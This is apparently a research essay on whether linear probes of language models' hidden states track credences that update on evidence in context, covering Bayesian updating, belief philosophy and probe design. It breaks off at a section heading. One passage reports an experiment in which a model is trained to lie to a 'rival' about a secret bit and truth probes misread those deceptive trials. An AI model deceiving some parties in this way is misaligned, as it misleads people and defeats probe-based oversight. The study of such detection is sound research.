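# Whether evidence in context moves a language model's decoded confidence as it would move a credence

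## Credences, probes and the question being tested

A language model is a neural network that continues text, and researchers can read from its inner workings a number that looks like confidence in what it writes. Suppose a researcher asks a model who directed *Fight Club*. The model answers "David Fincher", and a small classifier attached to the network outputs 0.8. The researcher then places an article crediting the film to somebody else before the same question and runs the model again. The classifier's output might fall to 0.3, stay the same or rise.

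Whether the article should change the 0.8 depends on what that number measures. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. A credence runs from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), and it should change when relevant evidence arrives. If 0.8 is the model's credence that Fincher directed the film, the article should lower it at least a little. But the classifier may only have learned that questions about famous films tend to be easy. In that case 0.8 is a fair estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, but it isn't a credence.

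### From hidden state to number

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and converts each one into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones and also transforms each token's vector separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. At the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

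A hidden state can carry information only about its own word and the text before it. The hidden state at the end of a question can therefore reflect the whole question and any document that came before it. In the *Fight Club* case, the document goes first so that it can affect every hidden state the researcher reads.

The classifier is called a probe. It is separate from the model, it leaves the model unchanged, and it receives the hidden state without the text that produced it. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply each number in the hidden state by a weight, add up the results and add a constant. A logistic function then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

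p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and the output p is the decoded confidence. A total of zero gives p = 0.5, 1.39 gives 0.8, and −1.39 gives 0.2. The weights come from labelled examples, such as answers a grader has marked right or wrong.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The model hedged somewhat in its reasoning, then answered York with a stated confidence of 85 out of 100. A linear probe on the hidden state just before the answer gave 0.665, which is still too high for a wrong answer but closer to the hedged tone of the reasoning.

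### Which proposition the number concerns

The probe in the York case is a correctness probe, trained to predict whether the model's own answer is right. A truth-value probe is trained to tell true statements from false ones, whoever wrote them. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained theirs on the hidden state at the full stop of short, uncontroversial sentences, for example about which country a city is in.

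A correctness probe concerns the proposition "my answer is right", while a truth-value probe concerns "this statement is true". The difference matters when a document in context changes the model's answer. If a model that answered York is given an article about Glasgow's year as City of Culture, it may well switch to Glasgow, and "my answer is right" is then a claim about Glasgow. The correctness probe's output could rightly rise on evidence against the original answer. A truth-value probe applied to the fixed sentence "York was the first UK City of Culture" still concerns York, so its output should fall.

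Both readings differ from the more familiar measures of a model's confidence, which Keeling and Street (2024) sort into three groups in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. Researchers can ask the model for a percentage. They can ask it the same question a hundred times and count how often it gives a particular answer, such as "David Fincher". Or they can present a statement, ask "True or False?", and look up the probability the model gives to the token "True".

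Token probabilities are predictions about text, and probable text can be false. Marks and Tegmark found that for sentences saying which country a city is *not* in, the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to a sentence correlated with its truth at −0.63. For negated Spanish translations, the correlation was −0.89. This happens because the model gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Asking "True or False?" avoids this problem, but the result is still the probability of a word.

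The evidence on confidence stated in words is mixed. Xi and colleagues found it badly inflated. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that infers a model's underlying belief from many of its responses. For the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it was a much worse summary. Both findings may well be right, because Xi and colleagues worked with models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

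### Calibration and AUROC

Researchers judge probes mainly on two properties, one of which is calibration. Confidence scores are calibrated if they match the rate of correct answers, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error measures how far scores fall short of this. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Zero is perfect. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, Xi and colleagues measured an error of 0.178 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence and 0.015 for the probe. On EntityQuestions, which they had not used to train the probe, the errors were 0.529 and 0.014.

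AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. For example, Qwen3-14B answered 26.7% of the EntityQuestions correctly, so a probe that output 0.267 every time would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

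The actual probe reached an AUROC of 0.913, so it clearly separates right answers from wrong ones, but much of that comes from separating easy questions from hard ones. When Xi and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the *same* question, AUROC fell to 0.650. They concluded that the probe mainly identifies which questions the model can answer, and is poor at picking the right answer from several attempts.

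### Memory and context

A model can get an answer from its parametric memory or from the context. Parametric memory is what the model learned in training and can recall without a document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) describes this knowledge as embedded in the model's weights. The context is the text that comes before the answer. Researchers call a question "closed-book" if the model has to answer it from parametric memory alone.

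A model's context and its memory can disagree. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a factual question preceded by the sentence "The capital of France is London." This is a context-memory conflict, a type of knowledge conflict that *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes from contradictions between documents and from inconsistencies within the model's memory.

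Augenstein notes that models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in training, which makes any experiment with documents harder to interpret. If the decoded confidence stays at 0.8 after a contradicting article, the probe may be insensitive to evidence, or the model may have ignored the article and the probe may be correctly decoding its unchanged confidence.

### The dispute

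Some researchers read a probe's output as a degree of belief. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, say that it can be interpreted this way, and call their truth-value probes "belief probes". Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, offer a fuller defence, testing probes against four criteria from Herrmann and Levinstein. The representation should be accurate. It should be coherent, which includes obeying the rules of probability and staying stable when a statement is rephrased. It should also work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in producing its output. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction reliably changed what the models did. Coherence, the criterion that covers the rules of probability, was only moderate, which is awkward for reading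 the output as a credence.

The sceptical case starts from the difference between predicting a model's success and finding a belief in it. An insurer's tables can give a well-calibrated probability that a driver will crash this year even if the driver has no opinion on the matter. Correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a model need not represent it. In that paper's experiments, a probe on the hidden state beat the best prediction from prompt features by only 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise. The comparison was demanding, because the prompt features included a category label that captured most of the difference in difficulty.

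Evidence from other models supports the same conclusion. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Llama3-70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and it reached 77.6% accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned to predict Llama3-70B's correctness, reached 78.2%. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes on one model's hidden states to predict another model's success, and these generally did about as well as probes on the second model's own hidden states. If another model's hidden states work about as well, much of what a correctness probe detects must be public information about the question.

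Hidden states seem to carry a small signal specific to the model. Ashuach and colleagues noticed that their models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide such a signal. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of roughly 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little across questions once the baseline included difficulty, but they still separated two answers to the same question. These experiments leave open whether the signal is a belief.

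Truth-value probes have a similar problem, because they must be trained on sentences whose truth nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that in such sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists. A probe could learn to detect any of these instead. In their earlier work, probes that had scored over 80% on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences, where guessing would score about 50%.

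Good calibration does not settle whether a probe's output is the model's credence either. Fitting adjusts the probe's weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so the scale on which 0.8 means "right 80% of the time" comes from the fitting, and the model need not contain any such scale. Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a credence from merely eliciting a calibrated probability. They think it plausible that language models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and they warn that current techniques for assessing credences may not track them even if they exist.

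### Why evidence could help

Both sides can accept every accuracy and calibration figure above, which suggests looking for a different kind of measurement. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a reason to look at updating, since a model's current prediction does not determine how the belief behind it will respond to new evidence. Two internal states count as the same belief only if they agree now and still agree after the same new evidence. For example, a credence and an estimate of question difficulty can both be 0.8 before the model reads a relevant document. The document should move the credence in a direction that depends on its content, but there is no particular reason to expect the difficulty estimate to move with it.

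Researchers have mostly validated probes in conditions where this could not show up. Marks and Tegmark used isolated statements, and Xi and colleagues used four closed-book benchmarks. Ashuach and colleagues included HotpotQA, a dataset that comes with supporting documents, but left the documents out to test memory. Schouten and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most earlier work on truth-value probes had used single facts. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma still described the effect of context on the internal representation of truth as unexplored in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which measures it.

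There are exceptions among correctness probes. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, predicted correctness both closed-book and with passages in the context, and got a higher AUROC with the passages (0.932 against 0.839 on their main test set). But they trained a separate detector for each setting, reasoning that a cue learned closed-book may not mean the same thing once a passage is present, so they did not measure how a single probe's reading changes when a document is added. Sarfati and colleagues came closer to measuring this. They removed an influential news article from the prompts of forecasting models, and their probes predicted which way the forecast moved in 84% of cases. But forecasts concern events that had not happened when the model was trained, so its parametric memory would usually have held little for an article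 to contradict.

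## What a credence should do with new evidence, and what rival signals would do instead

Under Bayes' rule, how far a credence should fall in the *Fight Club* case depends on how confident the model was before reading the contradicting article and how strong that article is as evidence.

### The odds calculation

Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, gives the rule in its usual form:

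P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". P(H), the prior, is the credence before the evidence arrives, and P(H|E) is the credence afterwards. The awkward term is P(E), because nobody knows how likely this particular article was to turn up. Writing the same rule for "not H" and dividing one equation by the other gets rid of it:

P(H|E) / P(not H|E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not H)]

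The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

A credence of 0.8 that Fincher directed the film means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose a supporting article is nine times as probable if he did as if he didn't. Its likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds become 36 to 1, a credence of about 0.97. A contradicting article with a ratio of 1/9 instead lowers the odds to 4 to 9, a credence of about 0.31. An irrelevant article is equally probable either way, so its ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 0.8.

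| Credence before | Article | Likelihood ratio | Credence after | Change in probability | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Supporting | 9 | 0.97 | +0.17 | +2.20 |
| 0.80 | Irrelevant | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | Contradicting | 1/9 | 0.31 | −0.49 | −2.20 |
| 0.50 | Contradicting | 1/9 | 0.10 | −0.40 | −2.20 |
| 0.99 | Contradicting | 1/9 | 0.92 | −0.07 | −2.20 |

The last column uses log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the contradicting article lowers the log odds by 2.20 whatever the prior. In probability, the same article lowers a credence of 0.8 by 0.49 but a credence of 0.99 by only 0.07. A reading that barely moves from 0.99 may therefore reflect the full effect of the evidence.

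Log odds suit linear probes because the total that goes into the logistic function is already the log odds of the output. A reading of 0.8 corresponds to a total of 1.39, and the contradicting article should lower it to −0.81.

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) turned the directions of these changes into requirements for language models. Confidence should rise on confirming evidence, fall on disconfirming evidence and stay the same on irrelevant evidence, and stronger confirming evidence should leave the model more confident than weaker confirming evidence. These requirements assume that H is the same proposition before and after the evidence. When they gave GPT-3.5-turbo conflicting evidence on mathematical word problems, its average stated confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93. This is not necessarily a violation, because the model was rating whatever answer it had just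 given, which may well have been the one the evidence favoured.

### Where the likelihood ratio comes from

A fairly reliable source would give a ratio of 9. Suppose a reference work answers yes-or-no questions about film credits correctly nine times in ten, whatever the true answer is. The probability that it answers "no" when asked whether Fincher directed the film is 0.1 if he did and 0.9 if he didn't, so a "no" has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9.

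For a source that is right only 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, and a denial should lower a credence of 0.8 only to 0.73. If the source is right half the time, a denial should have no effect. If it is right 30% of the time, a denial should raise the credence to 0.90.

Most articles name a director instead of answering yes or no, so agreement is stronger evidence than disagreement. Suppose there are ten other possible directors, all equally likely, and a mistaken source picks one of the wrong names at random. If somebody else made the film, a 90% reliable source would name Fincher only 1% of the time. An article naming Fincher then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.01, or 90, while one naming somebody else has a ratio of about 1/10. A credence therefore need not move equally far in both directions, even when both articles come from the same source.

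Researchers rarely know the correct likelihood ratio for a real document, but they often know which of two documents should have the larger ratio. Kim and colleagues wrote pairs of passages that supported the same answer, attributing one to an authoritative source and the other to an anonymous post or a private individual. A credence should move further in response to the authoritative passage.

### Four explanations and their predictions

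A probe's output could rise and fall in ways that look sensible without tracking a credence. It might predict difficulty from the question alone. It might respond to the answer string "David Fincher" regardless of what the text says about him. Or it might track what the conversation asserts, whether or not there is reason to trust the assertion. The table gives the change each explanation predicts in a reading that starts at 0.8 for "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*".

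| Text placed first | Credence | Question difficulty | Answer string present | What the conversation asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good source credits Fincher | Rises | No change | Rises | Rises |
| A good source credits somebody else and never mentions Fincher | Falls | No change | No change | Falls |
| A good source says that Fincher did *not* direct the film | Falls | No change | Rises | Falls |
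| A poor source credits somebody else | Falls slightly | No change | No change | Falls as far as with a good source |
| One supporting sentence, pasted five times | Rises as for one copy | No change | Rises with each copy | Rises, perhaps further with each copy |
| An article about Fincher's schooldays | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| An article on an unrelated subject | No change | No change | No change | No change |

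The most obvious experiment uses one supporting and one contradicting article, both from good sources. It can rule out question difficulty as the explanation for the decoded signal, but it can't distinguish a credence from a record of what the conversation asserts, because both would rise after the supporting article and fall after the contradicting one. Separating them requires varying the source while keeping the claim the same.

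A denial that contains Fincher's name is the best test of whether the decoded confidence is a credence or only detects the answer string, because it should lower a credence but raise a string detector's output. Repetition also helps tell them apart. Five independent reports should count five times as much as one, but pasted copies of a sentence should add almost nothing to a credence. Once a reader has seen the sentence, finding a copy is about equally likely whether the sentence is true or false, so the copy's likelihood ratio is about 1.

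The unrelated article is a control for how much a reading moves when any text is added. All four explanations predict that it will cause no change, so it cannot distinguish between them. Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's stated confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71. If an unrelated article lowers a probe's reading by 0.1, then a fall of 0.1 after a contradicting article is little evidence that the contradiction caused it.

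Real results may be messier than the table, because a linear probe adds up thousands of numbers and its output could mix two of these signals. For example, if a probe picks up a credence and also responds to the name, a denial might hardly move its output, because the two effects would partly cancel. A difficulty predictor's output may also change when text is added, since the hidden state at the end of the question depends on everything before it, but there is no reason for the change to follow the text's meaning.

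### Must a belief respond to evidence?

The test assumes that a state which never responds to evidence isn't a belief. Several philosophers defend a version of this claim. Helton (2020), in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*, argues that people must be *able* to revise their beliefs in response to strong counter-evidence, though they may seldom do it. Lowering the strength of a belief counts as revising it. The argument has two premises:

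1. Anybody who believes something and has strong, undefeated evidence against it is rationally obliged to revise the belief.
2. Nobody has such an obligation unless they can meet it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have.

It follows that a state which its owner cannot revise in this way is something else, such as a supposition or a pretence.

Helton tests this on an invented case in which a brain lesion leaves Sheryl unable to give up the idea that her local farmers' market is on Fridays. She sees flyers saying it has moved to Sundays, and even visits it on a Sunday by accident, but she still turns up every Friday. Helton denies that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays, though most people would probably say she does, because she sincerely says so, acts on it and reasons from it. These features don't prove belief, since pretences also guide action and people often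 reason from suppositions.

Helton admits that the result is counterintuitive at first, but the case is useful for thinking about probes. Mendozza and Søgaard's experiments with altered hidden states are good evidence that a model acts on the representation. Sheryl acts on hers too, so we still need a separate test of whether the representation responds to evidence.

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, makes a similar condition part of the definition of factual belief. ("Religious credence" is Van Leeuwen's name for a different attitude, unrelated to degrees of belief.) Factual beliefs are "evidentially vulnerable": they tend to disappear, without the believer choosing, when they lead to a contradiction or conflict with perception or other vulnerable beliefs. Somebody who looks in the garage and finds the bike missing stops believing that it is there, and may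 also stop believing that Bryan isn't riding it. Imaginings and assumptions made for the sake of argument aren't vulnerable in this way.

Van Leeuwen's evidence includes an experiment in which children aged three or five heard one character name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. One of the characters then named unfamiliar objects. The children tended to rely on the new names if the speaker had been accurate before, and otherwise went by how the objects looked. A signal that only recorded what the characters said would not have distinguished the accurate speaker from the inaccurate one.

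In *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, Flores reaches a conclusion close to Helton's with a different argument. Flores argues that one purpose of the concept of belief is to pick out the attitudes that people can change by offering evidence, so believing something requires a capacity to update it rationally. Flores applies this to degrees of belief as well as full belief, but rejects Helton's first premise because animals have beliefs and no rational obligations.

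The animal examples also show what the condition excludes. Bees seem to keep mental maps and update them when other bees' dances show where pollen is. Caterpillars find food by climbing towards the light, which normally means up a tree. When experimenters put a lamp at the bottom, the caterpillars climb down and starve. Their behaviour suits ordinary conditions, but new information cannot correct it. Similarly, a difficulty predictor can be accurate across thousands of ordinary questions, yet its output may not change when the context includes an article about the question at hand.

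### The objection that people resist evidence

People often fail to update their beliefs as they should. Mandelbaum describes experiments in which people formed a view on whether good firefighters take more risks or fewer, a subject on which most had no prior opinion. According to Haydar (2025), in *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, they kept that view when shown substantial evidence against it. Some people even become more confident, which is a bigger problem for Bayesian accounts of belief. In one study, people with strong opinions on the death penalty held them more strongly after seeing mixed evidence. In another, some committed Christians accepted an article purporting to show that the New Testament was fabricated, and then reported a stronger belief that Jesus was the son of God.

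Mandelbaum concludes that the system that updates people's beliefs protects their sense of themselves, and works more like an immune system than a Bayesian processor. If so, a probe reading that failed to fall after a contradicting article would respond to evidence no worse than many human beliefs do.

Haydar replies that most belief change follows the evidence. During the 2016 US election, for example, people who saw information on Facebook that went against their views became less polarised. In other studies, partisans gave more moderate answers when researchers paid them small sums for correct ones, which suggests that some of the original answers were displays of loyalty. Haydar explains the cases where beliefs don't follow the evidence by saying that people can't consider everything, so they draw mostly on the kind of evidence that served them before. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*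 similarly argues that the most damning violations are rare.

Some resistance to evidence is rational, since Bayesian updating can itself produce it, given a strong prior and a readiness to explain anomalies away (Gershman, 2019). For example, a prior of 0.99 falls only to 0.92 after an article with a likelihood ratio of 1/9. If the reader also suspects a hoax, the article becomes nearly as probable when the claim is true as when it is false, so the ratio moves towards 1 and the credence hardly falls.

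Flores deals with the remaining cases by distinguishing the capacity to respond to evidence from its exercise. Distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep the belief can mask the capacity. Even clinical delusions seem to fit this pattern. Patients go to some trouble to avoid counter-evidence, which would be pointless if it had no effect on them, and many give up their delusions during cognitive behavioural therapy.

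On Flores's account, masks can't excuse every failure to update. An attitude that fails to update when the conditions are right and nothing is masking the capacity isn't a belief. For a language model, the most obvious mask is that it didn't use the document. So a researcher should look for cases where the document clearly had an effect, such as those where the model now names a different director. If the reading for "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" stays at 0.8 in these cases, and the same thing happens across many questions, it is hard to keep calling the reading the model's credence.

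The result may still fall in between. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Van Leeuwen's later book objects that it draws too sharp a line between factual belief and other attitudes. On many subjects they care about, people respond to some counter-evidence and ignore the rest. A probe's reading might likewise shift with some counter-evidence and not with the rest.

### Why the right response is not enough

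A reading that passes every test in the table could still be a prediction of accuracy that takes the context into account, rather than a credence. An invigilator who sees a student consult a reliable textbook will become more confident that the student's answer is right. The invigilator's estimate responds to evidence and may be perfectly calibrated, but it isn't the student's belief.

A classifier could learn to do what the invigilator does. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo answered 67% of science questions correctly with no passage, 84% with a supporting passage and 57% with a conflicting one. A classifier trained on results like these would learn to raise its output for supporting passages and lower it for conflicting ones. With suitable examples, it could also learn to discount poor sources. This is a good reason to fit the probe before adding any documents, so that it can't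 learn these patterns.

Irrelevant text can partly distinguish a credence from a prediction of accuracy. The model's accuracy fell to 53% with an irrelevant passage, so a good accuracy predictor should fall too, but a credence about who directed *Fight Club* should not change. This test works only for a fixed statement, because a credence in "my answer is right" could reasonably fall as well if it accounted for the distracting effect of irrelevant text.

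### Which standards of belief bear on updating

Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) mostly describe a representation at a single moment. Coherence comes closest to a rule for updating, but they note that their version of it does not constrain how beliefs should change over time. Under conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for such changes, the new credence in any proposition after learning E and nothing stronger should equal the old credence in that proposition given E.

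They leave open whether a language model's beliefs must meet such a condition. Philosophers agree much less about rules for changing beliefs than about rules for beliefs held at one time, and methods for measuring such changes with probes were undeveloped at the time. But they think it may be reasonable to require some coherence of this kind within a single context.

One philosophical doubt about conditionalizing has less force for language models. Herrmann and Levinstein cite the view that people should *plan* to conditionalize, but are not irrational merely because they fail to carry out the plan. A language model with fixed weights starts every run in the same state, so the readings with and without the article come from two separate runs of the same system. In effect, the weights determine how the model will respond to any article. Comparing the two runs is therefore more like inspecting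 a plan than checking whether someone followed it.

Good updating can even make a credence less accurate. If a normally reliable source credits *Fight Club* to the wrong person, a rational reader's credence in the truth should fall. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but rejected the idea for most models because reasonableness is much harder to test. It is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the internet. Reasonableness is easier to test in an experiment with documents, because the researcher chooses the new evidence and can work out at least whether it should raise or lower a credence.

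If updating is uniform, a probe that responds properly to articles about films should also do so for articles about chemistry, without refitting.

Use is the standard that addresses the invigilator problem, because it requires the model to rely on the representation when it works out what to write. If an article has lowered the reading for Fincher and changed the model's answer, researchers can alter the hidden state to raise the reading again and see whether the model gives its original answer again. If the answer doesn't change, the reading may be only a good outside estimate.

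## Choosing the probe and fixing it before the documents are added

Probe readings taken before and after a document is added are comparable only if they concern the same claim and come from the same formula. The researcher therefore has to fix the proposition, the place in the network, the probe's weights and the scale before adding any documents.

### Holding the proposition fixed

With a truth-value probe, the researcher puts the same sentence at the end of both prompts. A correctness probe needs more care because the model may change its answer. Xi and colleagues read theirs just before the answer, before anything in the text ties the reading to York. The researcher can instead write "York" into both prompts and take the reading after it, but a probe trained on answers the model chose may then have to judge an answer the model would no longer give.

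Schouten and colleagues read each proposition twice. One version of the sentence says that a claim "is correct" and the other that it "is incorrect". If h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states for the two versions, the combined reading is:

p = ½ [1 − p(h⁻) + p(h⁺)]

Readings of 0.8 for "correct" and 0.3 for "incorrect" give 0.75, the average of 0.8 and 1 − 0.3. If a document raises both readings by 0.1, the result is still 0.75, so a drift that affects both versions equally cancels out. The two versions use "correct" and "incorrect" instead of simply inserting "not" because "four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children.

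### Token position and layer

Marks and Tegmark looked for where LLaMA-2-13B represents a statement's truth by copying hidden states between two runs of the model. One prompt ended with a false statement, that Chicago is in Canada, and the other with a true one about Toronto. They copied hidden states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far each copy shifted the output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". The copies that mattered were at the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the whole prompt. The name probably carries the city's identity, and the end of the prompt carries the answer the model is about to write, so the end of the statement was the most likely place for a representation of its truth.

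The readings came from the layer 15 hidden states at the full stop ending each statement. The last word was a worse choice because its hidden states sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

To choose a layer, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, measured the ratio of the distance between the true and false groups to the spread within each group. This ratio peaked at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama-2-7B it peaked only for statements about Spanish translations, so that model may have no good layer for truth in general.

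This method chooses the layer using only bare statements, so the documents' effects can't influence the choice. Trying every layer and then reporting the one with the most sensible shifts could make noise look like updating.

### Four ways to find the direction

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the methods differ in how they find it. Logistic regression uses labels, with y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one. It chooses w and b to minimise the sum over all training examples of:

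−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The penalty is small when the probe gives a true statement a high p, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0 for a true statement or 1 for a false one.

Marks and Tegmark point out that logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. If the model represents another feature, such as the topic, along a direction that isn't at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe away from the truth direction to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted probe may classify the training data better.

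Their alternative, mass-mean probing, takes the average hidden state of the true statements and subtracts the average for the false ones:

w = μ(true) − μ(false)

Marks and Tegmark first subtract the overall mean from every hidden state, so the probe needs no constant b. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) instead places the boundary halfway between the two group averages, which gives the same boundary when the groups are the same size. For test data resembling the training data, Marks and Tegmark also correct for how the features vary together, which gives p = σ(w·Σ⁻¹h), where Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. They omit this correction when the test data differ from the training data, as inputs that begin with a document do.

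Contrast-consistent search (CCS) needs no labels. It uses pairs of opposite statements and minimises the average of:

[1 − p(h⁺) − p(h⁻)]² + min{p(h⁺), p(h⁻)}²

The first term penalizes the two probabilities for not adding up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Readings of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Reversing the direction turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.1 and 0.9 without changing the loss, so the researcher still needs a few labelled statements to tell which end means "true".

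Schouten and colleagues found that CCS did not always settle on a good solution and that its directions varied a lot from layer to layer. They proposed contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), which looks for a mirror that turns each negated statement's hidden state into its partner's. It minimises the average of:

‖h⁺ − Ph⁻‖², where P = I − 2wwᵀ and w has length 1

I is the identity matrix, P is the reflection, and w is perpendicular to the mirror plane. CCR performed about as well as CCS and was more stable, but it also needs a few labels to show which direction means true.

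In larger models, the choice of probing method has little effect on accuracy but more effect on whether the probe finds a direction the model uses. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities, then pushed LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states along each probe's direction while the model judged false Spanish translations. The mass-mean direction moved the model's verdict 77% of the way to its verdict on true translations, compared with 13% for logistic regression. This favours mass-mean probing here, but fitting a second probe takes little compute, and a shift that appears with only one of them is suspect.

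### Training with or without premises

Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed a relevant premise. The two kinds of training support different conclusions.

A probe trained without premises cannot have learned how documents relate to labels. If a document changes the probe's output, the model must have changed the hidden state along a direction that already separated true from false. This would suggest that the model doesn't keep its prior belief separate from its belief in context. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may represent the updated belief along a different direction.

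A probe trained with premises can find that other direction, but it is open to the invigilator objection, since it may have learned to estimate truth from the premises. More generally, Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that if two labels agree on every training example, the training data doesn't determine which one the probe measures. In the school science data that Schouten and colleagues used, the premises supported the correct answer, so a probe trained with those premises could be measuring either "true" or "supported by the context".

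Jayabahu shows how badly a truth probe can fail when its training examples don't distinguish the truth from the answer a task requires. A language model learned a game in which it should report a secret bit (0 or 1) truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the required answer are the same. A truth probe trained only on those trials ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, although it had about twice as many training examples.

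Training without premises can cause such confusions too. Schouten and colleagues' second dataset contains claims about pictures that the model can't see, and it is often possible to tell from the wording alone which claims are true. A probe trained on these claims could learn only the wording, but if it did, putting a caption before a claim should not move its output in a sensible direction. Captions did move the mass-mean and logistic regression probes in that direction, so these had learned more than the wording. In general, probes trained without premises responded to context, though less than those trained with them.

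The main probe for the document test should be the one trained without premises. A probe trained with premises is a useful second measurement if the first shows no effect.

### Why refitting spoils the comparison

Suppose the researcher fits one probe without documents and another with them. If primes mark the values after the document arrives, the difference between the two totals is:

w·(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)·h′ + (b′ − b)

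Only the first term comes from a change in the model. The other two come from refitting the probe, so freezing the probe makes them zero.

Refitting the probe after the documents are added can produce the expected result by itself. Logistic regression with a freely fitted constant makes the probe's average output match the share of positive labels in its training data. Conflicting passages cut GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on Kim and colleagues' science questions by ten percentage points. If a correctness probe were fitted separately with and without those passages, its average output would fall by the same amount even if the hidden states contained no information about correctness.

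Jayabahu measured the effect of refitting by giving Llama-3.1-8B the same game under 15 different system prompts. A single probe, fitted on one prompt and frozen, had AUROCs on rival trials from 0.875 to 1.000 across the other 14. Probes refitted for each prompt ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, so refitting can make it look as though some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth. Under one prompt, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986.

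A frozen probe can fail too. Jayabahu froze probes fitted on prompts that stated the bit and applied them to prompts from which the model had to infer it. In one model the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000, so the information was still present but could not be decoded correctly with the old weights. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a milder case, in which the model's weights changed during further training. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a refitted probe's from 0.864 to 0.792. The paper notes that this gap doesn't show how much of the change was a rotation of the representation and how much was lost information.

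Jayabahu recommends reporting both the frozen and the refitted readings. The frozen reading measures whether a credence moved, and the refitted one helps explain a frozen reading that goes wrong.

### Calibrating the logit

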